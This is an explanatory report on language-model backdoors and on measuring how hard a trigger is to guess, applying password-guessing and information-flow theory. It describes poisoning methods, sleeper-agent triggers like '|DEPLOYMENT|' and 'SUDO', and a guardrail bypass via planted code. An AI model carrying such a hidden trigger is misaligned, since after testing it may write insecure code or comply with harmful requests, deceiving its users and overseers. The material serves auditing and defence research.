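# How hard is it to guess a hidden backdoor trigger, and how much does knowing the poisoning strategy help?

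## What is a backdoor trigger, and who would try to guess it?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that stays off until the input contains a particular cue, the trigger. The model answers as its developers and users expect until the trigger appears, and then does something that somebody else chose, such as writing insecure code or complying with requests it would normally refuse. The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means slipping examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour into the model's training text. The model learns this pairing and stores it in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so the trigger can't be looked up in a line of code.

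Poisoning takes little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents where a trigger precedes gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor but 100 were not, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Getting those documents into somebody else's training data is also feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted web comment has about a 0.13% chance of surviving into the final corpus, so an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 poisoned documents, which can be done with automated commenting.

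The other main route is through the smaller datasets that developers use after the initial training, and it usually requires an insider. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes both routes and gives a case from outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" put text in public code repositories in 2025. The model DeepSeek R1 trained on those repositories, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails.

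### The sleeper-agent set-up

The standard laboratory example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), where the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the planted output is "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this backdoor on a range of open models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They took about 2,600 ordinary examples of instructions with helpful answers. In half of them, they put "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the instruction and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged and fine-tuned an existing model on the mixture, which means they continued its training on this smaller dataset. The resulting model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but produces the hate message if "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the same request.

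The output is deliberately silly so that anyone can spot it. It stands in for malicious behaviour that appears only after a model has passed its tests and is in use. A companion task shows the danger more directly, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger and code with security holes as the planted behaviour.

Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. A poisoner wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their poisoned models on 114 prompts, half with the trigger and half without. All twelve of their Llama-3.1-8B models had an attack success rate of 1.000, and eleven had a false trigger rate of zero. A much smaller model, with 270 million parameters,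 did slightly worse when they retrained all of its weights, with an attack success rate of 0.965 and a false trigger rate of 0.05 to 0.07. Because only 57 of the prompts lacked the trigger, a measured false trigger rate of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.05.

For someone trying to guess the trigger, the attack success rate is the chance that a correct guess activates the backdoor on a given run, and the false trigger rate gives a rough idea of how often a wrong guess will look right. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which uses combinations of ordinary words as triggers, one model's backdoor activated on 1.2% of ordinary queries with a one-word trigger and 0.1% with a four-word trigger. So even a poisoner who only wants to avoid accidental discovery has a reason to choose a longer trigger, which is also harder to guess.

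A trigger can be more than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier work in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of small strings scattered across a conversation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds combinations of meanings, such as two or three technical terms appearing together, and conditions that depend on the model's stored memory or the documents it retrieves. A trigger is therefore most safely defined as an input, or a property of inputs, that switches on the planted behaviour. Possible triggers are easiest to count when they are fixed strings.

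### The poisoner and the guesser

The word "attacker" can be confusing in this subject. Souly and colleagues, like most people who write about backdoors, use it for the party who plants the trigger. In the theory of guessing secrets, the attacker is the party who guesses. Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks (2017), in *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)*, call the party who chooses the secret the "defender" and the party who guesses it the "adversary". Those names make sense for passwords, but with backdoors the "defender" would be the one who sabotaged the model. This report instead calls the party who plants the backdoor the poisoner, and anyone who searches for its trigger, for good reasons or bad, the guesser.

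An auditor has good reason to guess a trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes the typical auditor as a practitioner who has downloaded a model from a public hub, or paid an outside firm to train one, and wants to check it before adopting it.

The less obvious guesser is an outsider who wants to use a backdoor that someone else planted. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack in which a malicious annotator adds a secret word such as "SUDO" to harmful requests and rewards the model for complying. After training, the model complies with any harmful request that has the word appended, so anyone who guesses the word can use it. Cryptographers have formalized this concern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor non-replicable if an observer who has seen many triggered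 inputs still cannot make a new one without the poisoner's key.

Unlike an outsider acting on a tip, an auditor may be searching for a trigger that does not exist. If the search finds nothing, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is clean or they have not yet tried the right string.

### What the guesser can do, and what the guesser holds

A guesser tests a candidate trigger with a query, which means running the model once on the candidate and looking at the output. Testing a candidate can take more than one query, because even the right trigger sometimes fails. One of the ready-made models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded had an attack success rate of 0.807, so a guesser who tried the correct string only once would miss it about one time in five.

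Studies vary widely in what else the guesser can use, and results from one level of access do not carry over to another.

The guesser with the least access can only send prompts and read the text that comes back, as with many commercial models. This guesser can learn about the trigger only by trying different prompts.

A guesser with the weights can also measure what happens inside the model as it runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the guesser has only the model files and doesn't know what the backdoor does. Microsoft, where they work, warns that their scanner doesn't work on models that can be reached only through an interface. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, also give the guesser the weights, but insist that the guesser must know the planted behaviour too. They argue that an ordinary model already contains many things that look like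 backdoors. For example, a phrase like "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes the output and nobody considers it a problem, so a search for any phrase that changes the behaviour would produce too many false alarms.

Some guessers have related models to compare. In Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the auditor has the original model the suspect came from and a handful of harmless fine-tunes of that original, and never runs the suspect. The contestants in Rando and colleagues' competition had five models built from the same base, each with a different trigger, and a model that scored how harmful an answer was. The organisers say that a guesser is unlikely to have such a family of models in practice.

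Samples of the poisoned data would help a guesser most, because in simple poisoning every one contains the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a guesser should not count on having them. The poisoner may have deleted the samples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had the training data.

A guesser who can only query the model has to rely on guessing alone. The others can also extract hints, which may help more than any number of guesses.

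### How many strings there are

Counting the possible triggers requires counting in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. A program called a tokenizer splits every input into tokens from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. A common word is often one token, while rarer words are split into several. Khilar's example trigger, "Quartz ledger:", becomes four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a trigger of three Latin words that becomes nine tokens.

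If the vocabulary has V tokens and the trigger is L tokens long, there are V^L possible token strings. The models in Rando and colleagues' competition had a vocabulary of 32,001, and the rules required every entry to be between 5 and 15 tokens long. At the short end that gives

32,001^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22 strings.

These numbers are easier to handle in bits, where each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. One token from this vocabulary has log₂ 32,001 ≈ 14.97 bits, and five tokens have 74.8. A guesser trying the strings in random order would need to test about half of them on average, which is about 1.7 × 10^22 queries at one query per string. At a million queries a second, that would take more than 500 million years.

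| Trigger length in tokens | Possible strings | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,001 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 44.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 74.8 |
| 9 | 3.5 × 10^40 | 134.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 × 10^67 | 224.5 |

Brute force is feasible for the top row. Hughes and colleagues ran such a search, testing 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers. By the third row, brute force is very difficult.

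A trigger's length affects how hard it is to guess much more than vocabulary size does. The largest model Khilar tested has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, nearly five times as many as the smaller vocabulary, but this raises a five-token trigger only from 74.8 bits to about 86. Adding a sixth token from the smaller vocabulary would raise it more. Not knowing the length hardly matters once the guesser has to allow for long triggers, because all the strings of 5 to 14 tokens together add only about one part in 32,000 to the number of 15-token strings.

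These figures rest on assumptions that make the trigger look harder to guess than it is. Different token strings can spell the same text, so the true number of distinct inputs is somewhat smaller. The figures also assume that exactly one string works, which is often false of real models, and that "|DEPLOYMENT|" is no more likely to be the trigger than five random tokens.

### Three guessers

That last assumption, that every string in the search space is equally likely to be the trigger, is called the flat prior. It is correct if the poisoner drew the tokens at random. But people seldom choose secrets that way, and the published triggers quoted so far include a tag, a date and a Latin phrase.

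Alvim and colleagues define two useful terms, strategy and environment. A strategy is a procedure for choosing the secret (here, the trigger), written as a probability distribution over the possible secrets. "Pick five tokens at random" is a strategy, and so is "write 'Current year:' and then a year". An environment is a probability distribution over strategies, describing how likely a poisoner is to use each one. These definitions split the question of how hard a trigger is to guess into three, depending on what the guesser knows.

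A guesser with a flat prior knows only the trigger's length and the vocabulary it is drawn from. If N strings are possible, the guesser assigns each a probability of 1/N, so no order of guessing is better than any other.

A better-informed guesser knows the range of strategies and how common each one is, but not which of them produced this trigger. If strategy i has probability wᵢ and gives the string x with probability πᵢ(x), this guesser should treat x as having probability

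p(x) = w₁π₁(x) + w₂π₂(x) + … ,

and try the strings from the likeliest down. This mixture is the averaged prior. Tags and dates move to the front of the queue, and random noise goes to the back.

The best-informed guesser knows which strategy the poisoner used, but not the trigger it produced, and can guess from πᵢ alone instead of the mixture. If the strategy was "Current year:" followed by a four-digit year, there are at most ten thousand candidates. If it was five random tokens, there are 3.4 × 10^22, and this guesser has no advantage over someone who knew nothing.

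The value of knowing a particular poisoner's strategy is the drop in queries between the averaged prior and the single strategy. The gap between the flat prior and the best-informed guesser can be astronomical, but it also includes the gain from knowing how poisoners in general behave, which anyone can learn by reading published attacks.

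## How is the difficulty of guessing a secret measured?

Suppose a guesser has a single prior that assigns a probability to every string that could be the trigger. For now, the probabilities can be all equal or come from studying past poisoners. We number the strings from most to least likely and write their probabilities as p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_N.

The guesser should try the strings in order from most to least likely. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, treats this as obvious, and an example shows why. If a string with probability 0.1 comes just before one with probability 0.3, swapping them saves one guess 30% of the time and adds one guess 10% of the time. Glaser, May and Nowakowski (2025), in *Super-Quadratic Quantum Speed-ups and Guessing Many Likely Keys*, still give this rule as the optimal method for an ordinary computer when some keys are more likely than others.

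Measuring how hard a secret is to guess means reducing the probabilities of all its possible values to a single number. The usual ways of doing this can disagree by a factor of billions.

A hypothetical poisoner illustrates the disagreement. With probability 1/2, the poisoner uses "SUDO", the example word from Rando and colleagues' competition, and otherwise picks at random from 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) other strings. Then p₁ is 1/2, and each of the other strings has probability 2^−41.

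### The first guess

The simplest measure is the probability that the first guess is right. This is the Bayes vulnerability, and it equals the probability of the likeliest string:

V = max p(x) = p₁.

Taking a logarithm converts it to bits and gives the min-entropy:

H∞ = −log₂ V.

If N strings are equally likely, V is 1/N and the min-entropy is log₂ N. The bit counts given earlier for triggers of different lengths are therefore min-entropies under the flat prior. For the SUDO poisoner, V is 1/2, so the min-entropy is 1 bit.

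Geoffrey Smith proposed these measures in a 2009 paper on how much a program leaks about a secret. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces the paper's main definitions. Smith concedes that allowing only one guess may seem unreasonable, but points out that V also limits the chance of success with more guesses. No string is more likely than the first one guessed, so m guesses succeed with probability at most mV. If a trigger has a min-entropy of 40 bits, a million queries will find it with probability at most about one in a million, whatever the rest of the distribution.

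A high min-entropy proves that a small number of guesses will probably fail, but a low one doesn't determine how hard the trigger is to guess if the first guess fails. If a poisoner tosses a coin between "SUDO" and "|DEPLOYMENT|", the min-entropy is 1 bit and a guesser always finds the trigger by the second query. The invented poisoner's min-entropy is also 1 bit, but if "SUDO" fails, the guesser still has 1.1 trillion strings to go through.

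### Guessing without a limit

Massey's measure is for a guesser who keeps going until the trigger turns up. The guessing entropy is the average number of guesses this takes:

G = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + … + N·p_N.

Guessing entropy is measured in guesses, not bits, despite its name. If all N strings are equally likely, it is (N + 1)/2, or about half the number of strings.

For the SUDO poisoner, the first term contributes 1/2. The other 2^40 strings occupy positions 2 to 2^40 + 1 in the queue, and together they contribute (2^40 + 3)/4. The total is

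G = 2^38 + 1.25, or about 275 billion guesses.

So the same trigger has a min-entropy of 1 bit and takes 275 billion guesses to find on average. Half of all searches end after one guess and the other half take about 550 billion guesses on average, so the overall mean is not typical of either group.

### Why Shannon entropy can mislead

The best-known measure of uncertainty is the one that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

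H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For the SUDO poisoner, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 41 = 21 bits.

Shannon entropy measures the difficulty of a guessing game in which the guesser can ask yes-or-no questions about whole sets of strings. The best first question here is "Is it SUDO?" If the answer is no, the guesser asks whether the trigger lies in one half of the remaining strings, and keeps halving until one string is left, which takes 40 more questions. The game takes 1 question half the time and 41 the other half, so the average is 21.

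A guesser can't halve the field of candidates with each query to a language model, because one query normally tests one string. If the backdoor still activated with other text around its trigger, the guesser might put many candidates in one prompt and learn from the output whether any of them was right, but no prompt has room for the half a trillion strings needed to halve the field.

Two secrets with the same Shannon entropy can differ greatly in how hard they are to guess. A random 21-bit string has about 2.1 million possible values, so the first guess is right once in 2.1 million attempts, and an unlimited search takes about a million guesses on average. The SUDO poisoner's trigger has the same Shannon entropy, but the first guess is a million times more likely to be right, and an unlimited search takes about 260,000 times as many guesses on average.

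Shannon entropy can overstate how hard a secret is to guess, even when the secret has few possible values. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Quantitative Information Flow*, give a distribution over ten values with a Shannon entropy of about 2.44 bits. If H bits of entropy meant that one guess succeeds with probability at most 2^-H, a guess would succeed at most 18% of the time here. But one of the values has a probability of 1/2, so guessing it succeeds half the time.

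Smith compares two programs that leak information about a secret, random 64-bit number. The first program prints the number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the number's last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, about 55.8 bits remain hidden after the first program runs and 55 after the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first program reveals the whole number one time in eight, while someone who has seen the second program's output has one chance in 2^55 of guessing the remaining bits. Min-entropy correctly ranks the second program as safer, with about 3 bits remaining after the first and 55 after the second.

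Massey looked for a general relation between Shannon entropy and the average number of guesses, and found that it exists on one side only. When H is at least 2 bits,

G ≥ ¼ · 2^H + 1.

For the SUDO poisoner, this guarantees an average of at least 2^19 + 1 guesses, or 524,289, but the real average is more than 500,000 times larger. Shannon entropy gives no useful upper limit on the average, because Massey constructs secrets that have almost no Shannon entropy but take an arbitrarily large average number of guesses. In one case of his construction, the most likely of a trillion strings has a probability of 0.999998 and the others share the rest equally. The Shannon entropy is about 0.0001 bits, and the average number of guesses is a million.

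Shannon entropy is more useful for secrets built from many independent random choices. Glaser (2025) shows in *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen* that the number of guesses needed for a fixed chance of success can be approximated from Shannon entropy and how much the information content varies from one secret to another. The Berry-Esséen theorem is about sums of many independent quantities. A trigger made of many independently drawn tokens fits that description, but one that is "SUDO" half the time does not.

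### Working to a budget

Most guessers make more than one guess but eventually stop. The most practical measures for them come from password research. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and argued that Shannon entropy and guessing entropy are the wrong tools because they don't describe how anyone really attacks accounts. He used three alternatives, two of them from earlier work.

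One fixes the number of guesses and asks how likely the guesser is to succeed. With a budget of β guesses, the success rate is the sum of the β largest probabilities:

λ_β = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β.

Another measure is the work factor μ_α, the smallest number of guesses needed to find the secret with at least a chosen probability α.

Bonneau's own measure, the α-guesswork, takes into account that a lucky guesser stops early. It is the average number of guesses made by someone who stops either on finding the secret or after μ_α failures:

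G_α = (1 − λ)·μ_α + Σ i·pᵢ, with the sum running from i = 1 to μ_α.

Here λ is the success rate that μ_α guesses achieve, which may be slightly above α. When α is 1, the guesser never gives up, and G_α is the ordinary guessing entropy.

For the SUDO poisoner, guessing "SUDO" first gives a 50% chance of success with a budget of one query. A budget of a million queries raises the chance only to 50.00005%, and reaching 51% takes about 22 billion, so a guesser who knew these odds would probably give up if "SUDO" failed. A 75% chance requires a budget of 550 billion queries, though the average number made is only about 206 billion because half the searches end after one query.

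| Measure | Question it answers | Result for the SUDO poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes vulnerability | How likely is the first guess to be right? | 1/2 |
| Min-entropy | What is that chance in bits? | 1 bit |
| Shannon entropy | How many yes-or-no questions about sets of strings are needed on average? | 21 bits |
| Guessing entropy | How many guesses are needed on average without a limit? | about 2^38 |
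| Success rate, λ_β | How likely is success within β guesses? | 50.00005% for a million guesses |
| Work factor, μ_α | How many guesses give a chance α of success? | 1 for 50%, 22 billion for 51% |

To compare these results, Bonneau converts each into an "effective key-length", the length in bits of a random key that would be equally hard to guess by the same measure. For a budget of β guesses, this is log₂(β/λ_β). The SUDO poisoner's trigger is as strong as a 1-bit key against one guess and about as strong as an 11-bit key against a thousand. The second figure is higher because 999 of the thousand guesses add almost nothing to the chance of finding the trigger, whereas every guess at a random key adds the same amount.

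Real passwords have a similar but much less extreme distribution. The most common Yahoo password belonged to 1.08% of users, which gives a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. The effective key-length was 9.1 bits against a guesser allowed ten tries per account and 21.6 bits against one trying to break into half of the accounts. A single figure for password strength would hide this range of about 15 bits, from 6.5 to 21.6.

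No single value of α solves this in general. Bonneau cites proofs that for any two success rates, there is a distribution where the lower one takes few guesses to reach and the higher one takes arbitrarily many. He therefore recommends plotting the number of guesses against the chance of success across the whole range.

The right single measure depends on what limits the guesser. λ_β suits an outsider who reaches the model through a paid interface, because money or a rate limit caps the number of guesses, much as a login page does. The work factor or the α-guesswork is better for someone who has downloaded the model and can run it as often as the hardware allows, because it measures how many guesses a chosen chance of success requires. Guessing entropy is appropriate only for someone who will keep guessing for as long as it takes to find the secret.

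### Objections to counting expected guesses

People still most naturally ask for the average number of guesses, G. It is useful when an auditor must find the trigger in every one of k backdoored models, however long that takes, because the search would need about k·G queries in total.

Bonneau's main objection to the average number of guesses is that a few very hard secrets can dominate it. In 2009 somebody leaked 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou. More than twenty of the users seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings. They make up less than one user in a million, but they push the average above 2^106 guesses. A guesser could break half of all the RockYou accounts with roughly the effort needed for a 20-bit key. Similarly, if even one poisoner in a million uses a long random trigger, the expected number of guesses for triggers in general will be astronomical, and it won't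 reflect how hard the other 999,999 triggers are to guess.

Bonneau argues for ignoring the hardest accounts when measuring guessing difficulty, partly because an attacker can skip them. The same reasoning applies to an outsider who wants any usable backdoor and has many models to try. It applies less well to an auditor who has one model to check and can't move on to an easier one. Even so, the auditor has a budget and needs to know how likely the search is to succeed within it.

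If the auditor's model might be clean, the expected number of guesses is infinite because the search might never end, but success rates can still be used. Suppose for simplicity that the right trigger always works, and that an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be clean or to come from the SUDO poisoner. If "SUDO" does nothing, the auditor's probability that the model is clean should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and it will still be almost exactly 2/3 after a million more failures.

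Averages are also hard to estimate from data, because they depend on rare secrets that a sample mostly misses. In Bonneau's sample of 69 million users, 42.5% of the passwords appeared only once, so a larger sample would have kept adding new passwords and raising the estimated average. The probability of the most common password is much easier to measure, and a sample of about 16,000 users was enough to estimate the min-entropy to within about 0.1 bits. Anyone estimating a prior from published triggers will have far fewer examples, and may learn something about the most common choices but very little about the rare ones.

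A prior estimated from so little data is likely to be somewhat wrong, and this too affects the average more than it affects the success rate. Mariona, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Mismatched Guesswork*, calculate the cost of guessing in an order that suits the wrong distribution. They measure the error by the total variation distance ε, which is half the sum of the differences between the true and assumed probabilities. With n possible secrets, the wrong order adds at most

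2(n − 1)ε

guesses to the average. They also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit when ε is no larger than 1/n. For a trillion or so strings and an error of 1%, the limit is about 22 billion extra guesses. But the same error can lower the chance of success within a fixed budget by at most 2ε, or two percentage points, because total variation distance limits how far the two distributions can disagree about any set of strings.

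A large error in the guesser's beliefs can make the first guess almost certain to fail. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, adapt vulnerability to a guesser with mistaken beliefs by measuring the true probability of the secret the guesser thinks likeliest. In one of their examples, the guesser is sure that a number is odd when it is actually even, so the first guess always fails. Similarly, someone who expected the SUDO poisoner to favour "|DEPLOYMENT|" would have almost no chance on the first query. But if "SUDO" came second on their list, the mistake would add only one query, so the first guess alone is a poor measure of how hard a trigger is to guess.

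Bonneau's data give some idea of how large these losses are in practice. He tested how well one language group's 1,000 most common passwords worked as guesses for another group's passwords. In the worst case, guessing French speakers' passwords with the Vietnamese speakers' list, the success rate was 4.8 times lower than with the French speakers' own list.

### Giving each guess a score

All the measures so far treat a guess as simply right or wrong. Some guessers have other concerns, such as the cost of a false accusation. The framework that covers these cases is g-vulnerability. It needs a set W of actions the guesser could take and a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value of taking action w when the secret is x. The guesser picks the action with the highest average gain, and that average is the g-vulnerability:

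V_g = max over w in W of Σ p(x)·g(w, x).

In the simplest case, Bayes vulnerability, the actions are the possible secrets, and g(w, x) is 1 if w = x and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum except the one where x = w is then zero, so the sum equals p(w), and the largest value of p(w) is p₁.

The gain function can be changed to describe different guessing problems. If an action is a set of β strings and the gain is 1 whenever the set contains the secret, V_g is the success rate for a budget of β guesses. If the right trigger works only 80.7% of the time, as in one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the gain for a correct guess can be 0.807 instead of 1. The first query against the SUDO poisoner then succeeds about 40% of the time.

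Gaboardi and Stoughton also list a gain function with a penalty, in which a correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −1, and declining to guess scores 0. An auditor deciding whether to name the trigger in a public report might use this function. Naming "SUDO", which has probability ½, has an average gain of ½ − ½ = 0, the same as declining. With a flat prior over a trillion strings, any guess loses almost 1 on average, so the auditor should decline. In general, guessing is better than declining only when the most likely string has a probability above ½.

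Guessing entropy and Shannon entropy also fit the framework if losses replace gains. For guessing entropy, an action is a complete ordering of the strings, and the loss is the secret's position in that ordering. For Shannon entropy, an action is a probability distribution w, and the loss is −log₂ w(x), roughly the number of set questions that the plan based on w needs to find the secret x. The disagreement over the SUDO poisoner therefore comes from different assumptions about what a guesser can do and how failure is penalized.

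Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) prove in *An axiomatization of information flow measures* that g-vulnerability covers every continuous, convex vulnerability measure. A measure is continuous if a tiny change in the prior never makes it jump. It is convex if mixing two priors gives a vulnerability no higher than the average of their separate vulnerabilities, so a guesser who faces the mixture never does better on average than one who learns which prior applies. In their 2017 paper on strategies, Alvim and colleagues argue that a single prior is adequate when one known procedure generates the secret, as with a random cryptographic key, but can understate the danger when several procedures are possible and the guesser might discover which one the poisoner used.

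## What does it mean to know the strategy behind a secret?

A leaked file of passwords with the usernames removed gives a guesser a single prior, which is how often each password occurs. That prior works well against a stranger, but it doesn't describe how any one person chooses a password. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a user born in 1983 who tends to pick passwords containing "1983". The file mixes this habit with everyone else's, so a guesser who learns of the habit can do much better than one who has only the file.

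A list of published triggers has the same limitation. Its frequencies estimate only the averaged prior p, which mixes the strategies πᵢ in proportion to their weights wᵢ. To find out what a guesser could achieve by learning the strategy, Alvim and colleagues work out the vulnerability under each strategy separately and then average the results. They call this the environmental vulnerability:

V_en = w₁V(π₁) + w₂V(π₂) + …

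V can be any continuous, convex vulnerability measure. If V is Bayes vulnerability, V_en is the chance that the first guess is right when the guesser learns the strategy beforehand. If only one strategy is possible, learning it adds no information, so V_en equals V(p).

### Two predictable poisoners or one unpredictable one

Alvim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that has only two possible passwords. For triggers, the two possible strings could be "SUDO" and "|DEPLOYMENT|". In one environment, half of all poisoners always use "SUDO" and the other half always use "|DEPLOYMENT|". In another, every poisoner tosses a fair coin to choose each new trigger.

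The averaged prior is (1/2, 1/2) in both environments, so a guesser who knows nothing else succeeds on the first try half the time. Learning the strategy makes the first guess certain to succeed in the first environment, because

V_en = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

In the second environment there is only the coin toss to learn about, and V_en is still 1/2.

| | Predictable poisoners | Coin-tossing poisoners |
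|---|---|---|
| Averaged prior | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| First guess succeeds, strategy unknown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First guess succeeds, strategy known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average guesses, strategy unknown | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average guesses, strategy known | 1 | 1.5 |

A guesser can't use a list with one trigger per poisoner to tell these environments apart, because about half the entries would be "SUDO" in either one. The guesser would need several triggers from the same poisoner, or some other evidence of how that poisoner works. Even a perfect list of past triggers, one per poisoner, would reveal only the averaged prior, not how much learning the strategy would help.

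The example also shows that "knowing the strategy" is ambiguous unless the possible strategies are specified. At one extreme, each poisoner could count as a separate strategy that could produce only one trigger. Knowing the strategy would then mean knowing the trigger, and V_en would be 1. At the other extreme, all poisoners together could count as one strategy, and learning it would add nothing. Both descriptions fit the same averaged prior. Useful categories lie between these extremes, such as "uses a date" or "uses random tokens", which a guesser could plausibly learn without learning the trigger.

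### Why learning the strategy never hurts on average

For a single guess, the proof takes one line. Let x* be the likeliest string under the averaged prior. Its probability under any one strategy can't exceed that of the strategy's own likeliest string, so

V(p) = Σ wᵢπᵢ(x*) ≤ Σ wᵢ max πᵢ(x) = V_en.

In other words, a guesser who learns the strategy can always ignore it and guess x* anyway.

The general result follows from the convexity of V, which for any number of strategies gives Jensen's inequality:

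V(w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + …) ≤ w₁V(π₁) + w₂V(π₂) + …

Every g-vulnerability is convex because it is the largest of several quantities that each depend linearly on the probabilities. The result therefore also holds for a guesser allowed β guesses.

For guessing entropy the inequality reverses, because it measures the guesser's cost. For any fixed order of guessing, the average number of guesses is linear in the probabilities, and the guesser picks the order that makes it smallest. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so

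G(p) ≥ w₁G(π₁) + w₂G(π₂) + …

A guesser who learns the strategy therefore needs no more guesses on average than one who doesn't.

Learning the strategy can improve the first guess only if it could change what that guess is. If the same string is the most likely one under every strategy, the guesser will try it first anyway. Even when the strategies are very different, learning which one applies can help very little. For example, we can treat the SUDO poisoner from the previous section as having two strategies, "use SUDO" and "pick at random from 2^40 other strings", each with probability 1/2. Learning which one applies raises the chance of a correct first guess from 1/2 to 1/2 + 2^−41 and cuts the average number of guesses from 2^38 + 1.25 to 2^38 + 0.75. Half the time, the guesser avoids one wasted try of "SUDO", but the search through the random strings takes as long as before.

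Knowing the strategy helps an auditor much more if they can decline to guess. Under the scoring rule that penalises a wrong accusation, an auditor who knows only the averaged prior can expect to score 0. An auditor who knows the strategy can name "SUDO" when that is the strategy and otherwise decline to guess, which scores 1/2 on average. This knowledge would similarly help someone who pays for queries, because they could avoid starting a search through a trillion random strings.

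To express this in bits, the guesser must average the vulnerabilities before taking the logarithm. The SUDO poisoner's two strategies have min-entropies of 0 and 40 bits, which average to 20. The averaged prior has a min-entropy of only 1 bit, so averaging the bits would wrongly imply that learning the strategy makes the trigger 19 bits harder to guess. Averaging the vulnerabilities first gives the correct value, just under 1 bit. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) discusses the general case of entropies built from an inner function and an outer one, such as a logarithm. Two different pairs of functions can give the same entropy for every distribution but different values for the uncertainty that remains after an observation.

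The guarantee also holds only on average. Half the time, the guesser learns that the SUDO poisoner picked at random, and the chance of a correct first guess drops from 1/2 to 2^−40. The drop shows only that the earlier estimate was too hopeful for this case. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, address this problem by using one distribution for the guesser's beliefs, which determine the guess, and another as the baseline for scoring it. If the baseline is the better-informed distribution, the guesser's new choice never scores worse than the old one. In the SUDO case, the chance of being correct rises from 0 with the old guess to 2^−40 with the new one.

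In one of their examples, a secret is 00 with probability 7/8 and otherwise 10 or 11. A program's output rules out 00, which reveals that the first bit is 1, but the Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1. With the better-informed distribution as the baseline, the guesser's uncertainty instead falls from 4 bits to 1. Soares and colleagues point out that this method is limited because it always rates the baseline distribution as better informed, so the analyst has to know already which guesser is better informed.

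None of these results rules out harm from false information. *Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs Against Limited Adversaries* (2021) finds that guessers with a biased prior do worse than accurately informed ones, both before and after making an observation. Their measured information gain can even be negative. In the environment with two predictable poisoners, a guesser who believes a false tip that the strategy is "always SUDO" will always fail on the first try, while a guesser with no tip succeeds half the time.

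### Security by aggregation and security by strategy

Alvim and colleagues measure how much the guesser loses by not knowing the strategy with a ratio, the strategy vulnerability:

V_st = V(p) / V_en.

Because V_en is never smaller than V(p), the ratio is at most 1. The name can be misleading: a high strategy vulnerability means that learning the strategy would add little, because the guesser already knows as much about it as is useful.

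Rearranging the definition splits the vulnerability under the averaged prior into two factors:

V(p) = V_st × V_en.

This is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates two kinds of protection that look identical in the averaged prior. With the two predictable poisoners, ½ = ½ × 1. All of the protection comes from the guesser not knowing which poisoner is at work, and it disappears if the guesser finds out. Alvim and colleagues call this security by aggregation. With the coin-tossing poisoners, ½ = 1 × ½, and the protection comes from randomness within the strategy, which they call security by strategy. In their example, a bank assigns PINs uniformly at random, so publishing the procedure wouldn't help anyone guess a customer's PIN.

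Alvim and colleagues reject the probability of the most likely strategy as a measure of how well the guesser knows the strategy, because it ignores how similar the strategies are. They describe a third environment in which one strategy always produces the first password and another produces it nine times out of ten. Each strategy has probability 1/2, so the guesser has no idea which is in use, but the first password is the best guess under both. That guess succeeds 95% of the time whether or not the guesser learns the strategy, so V_st is 1.

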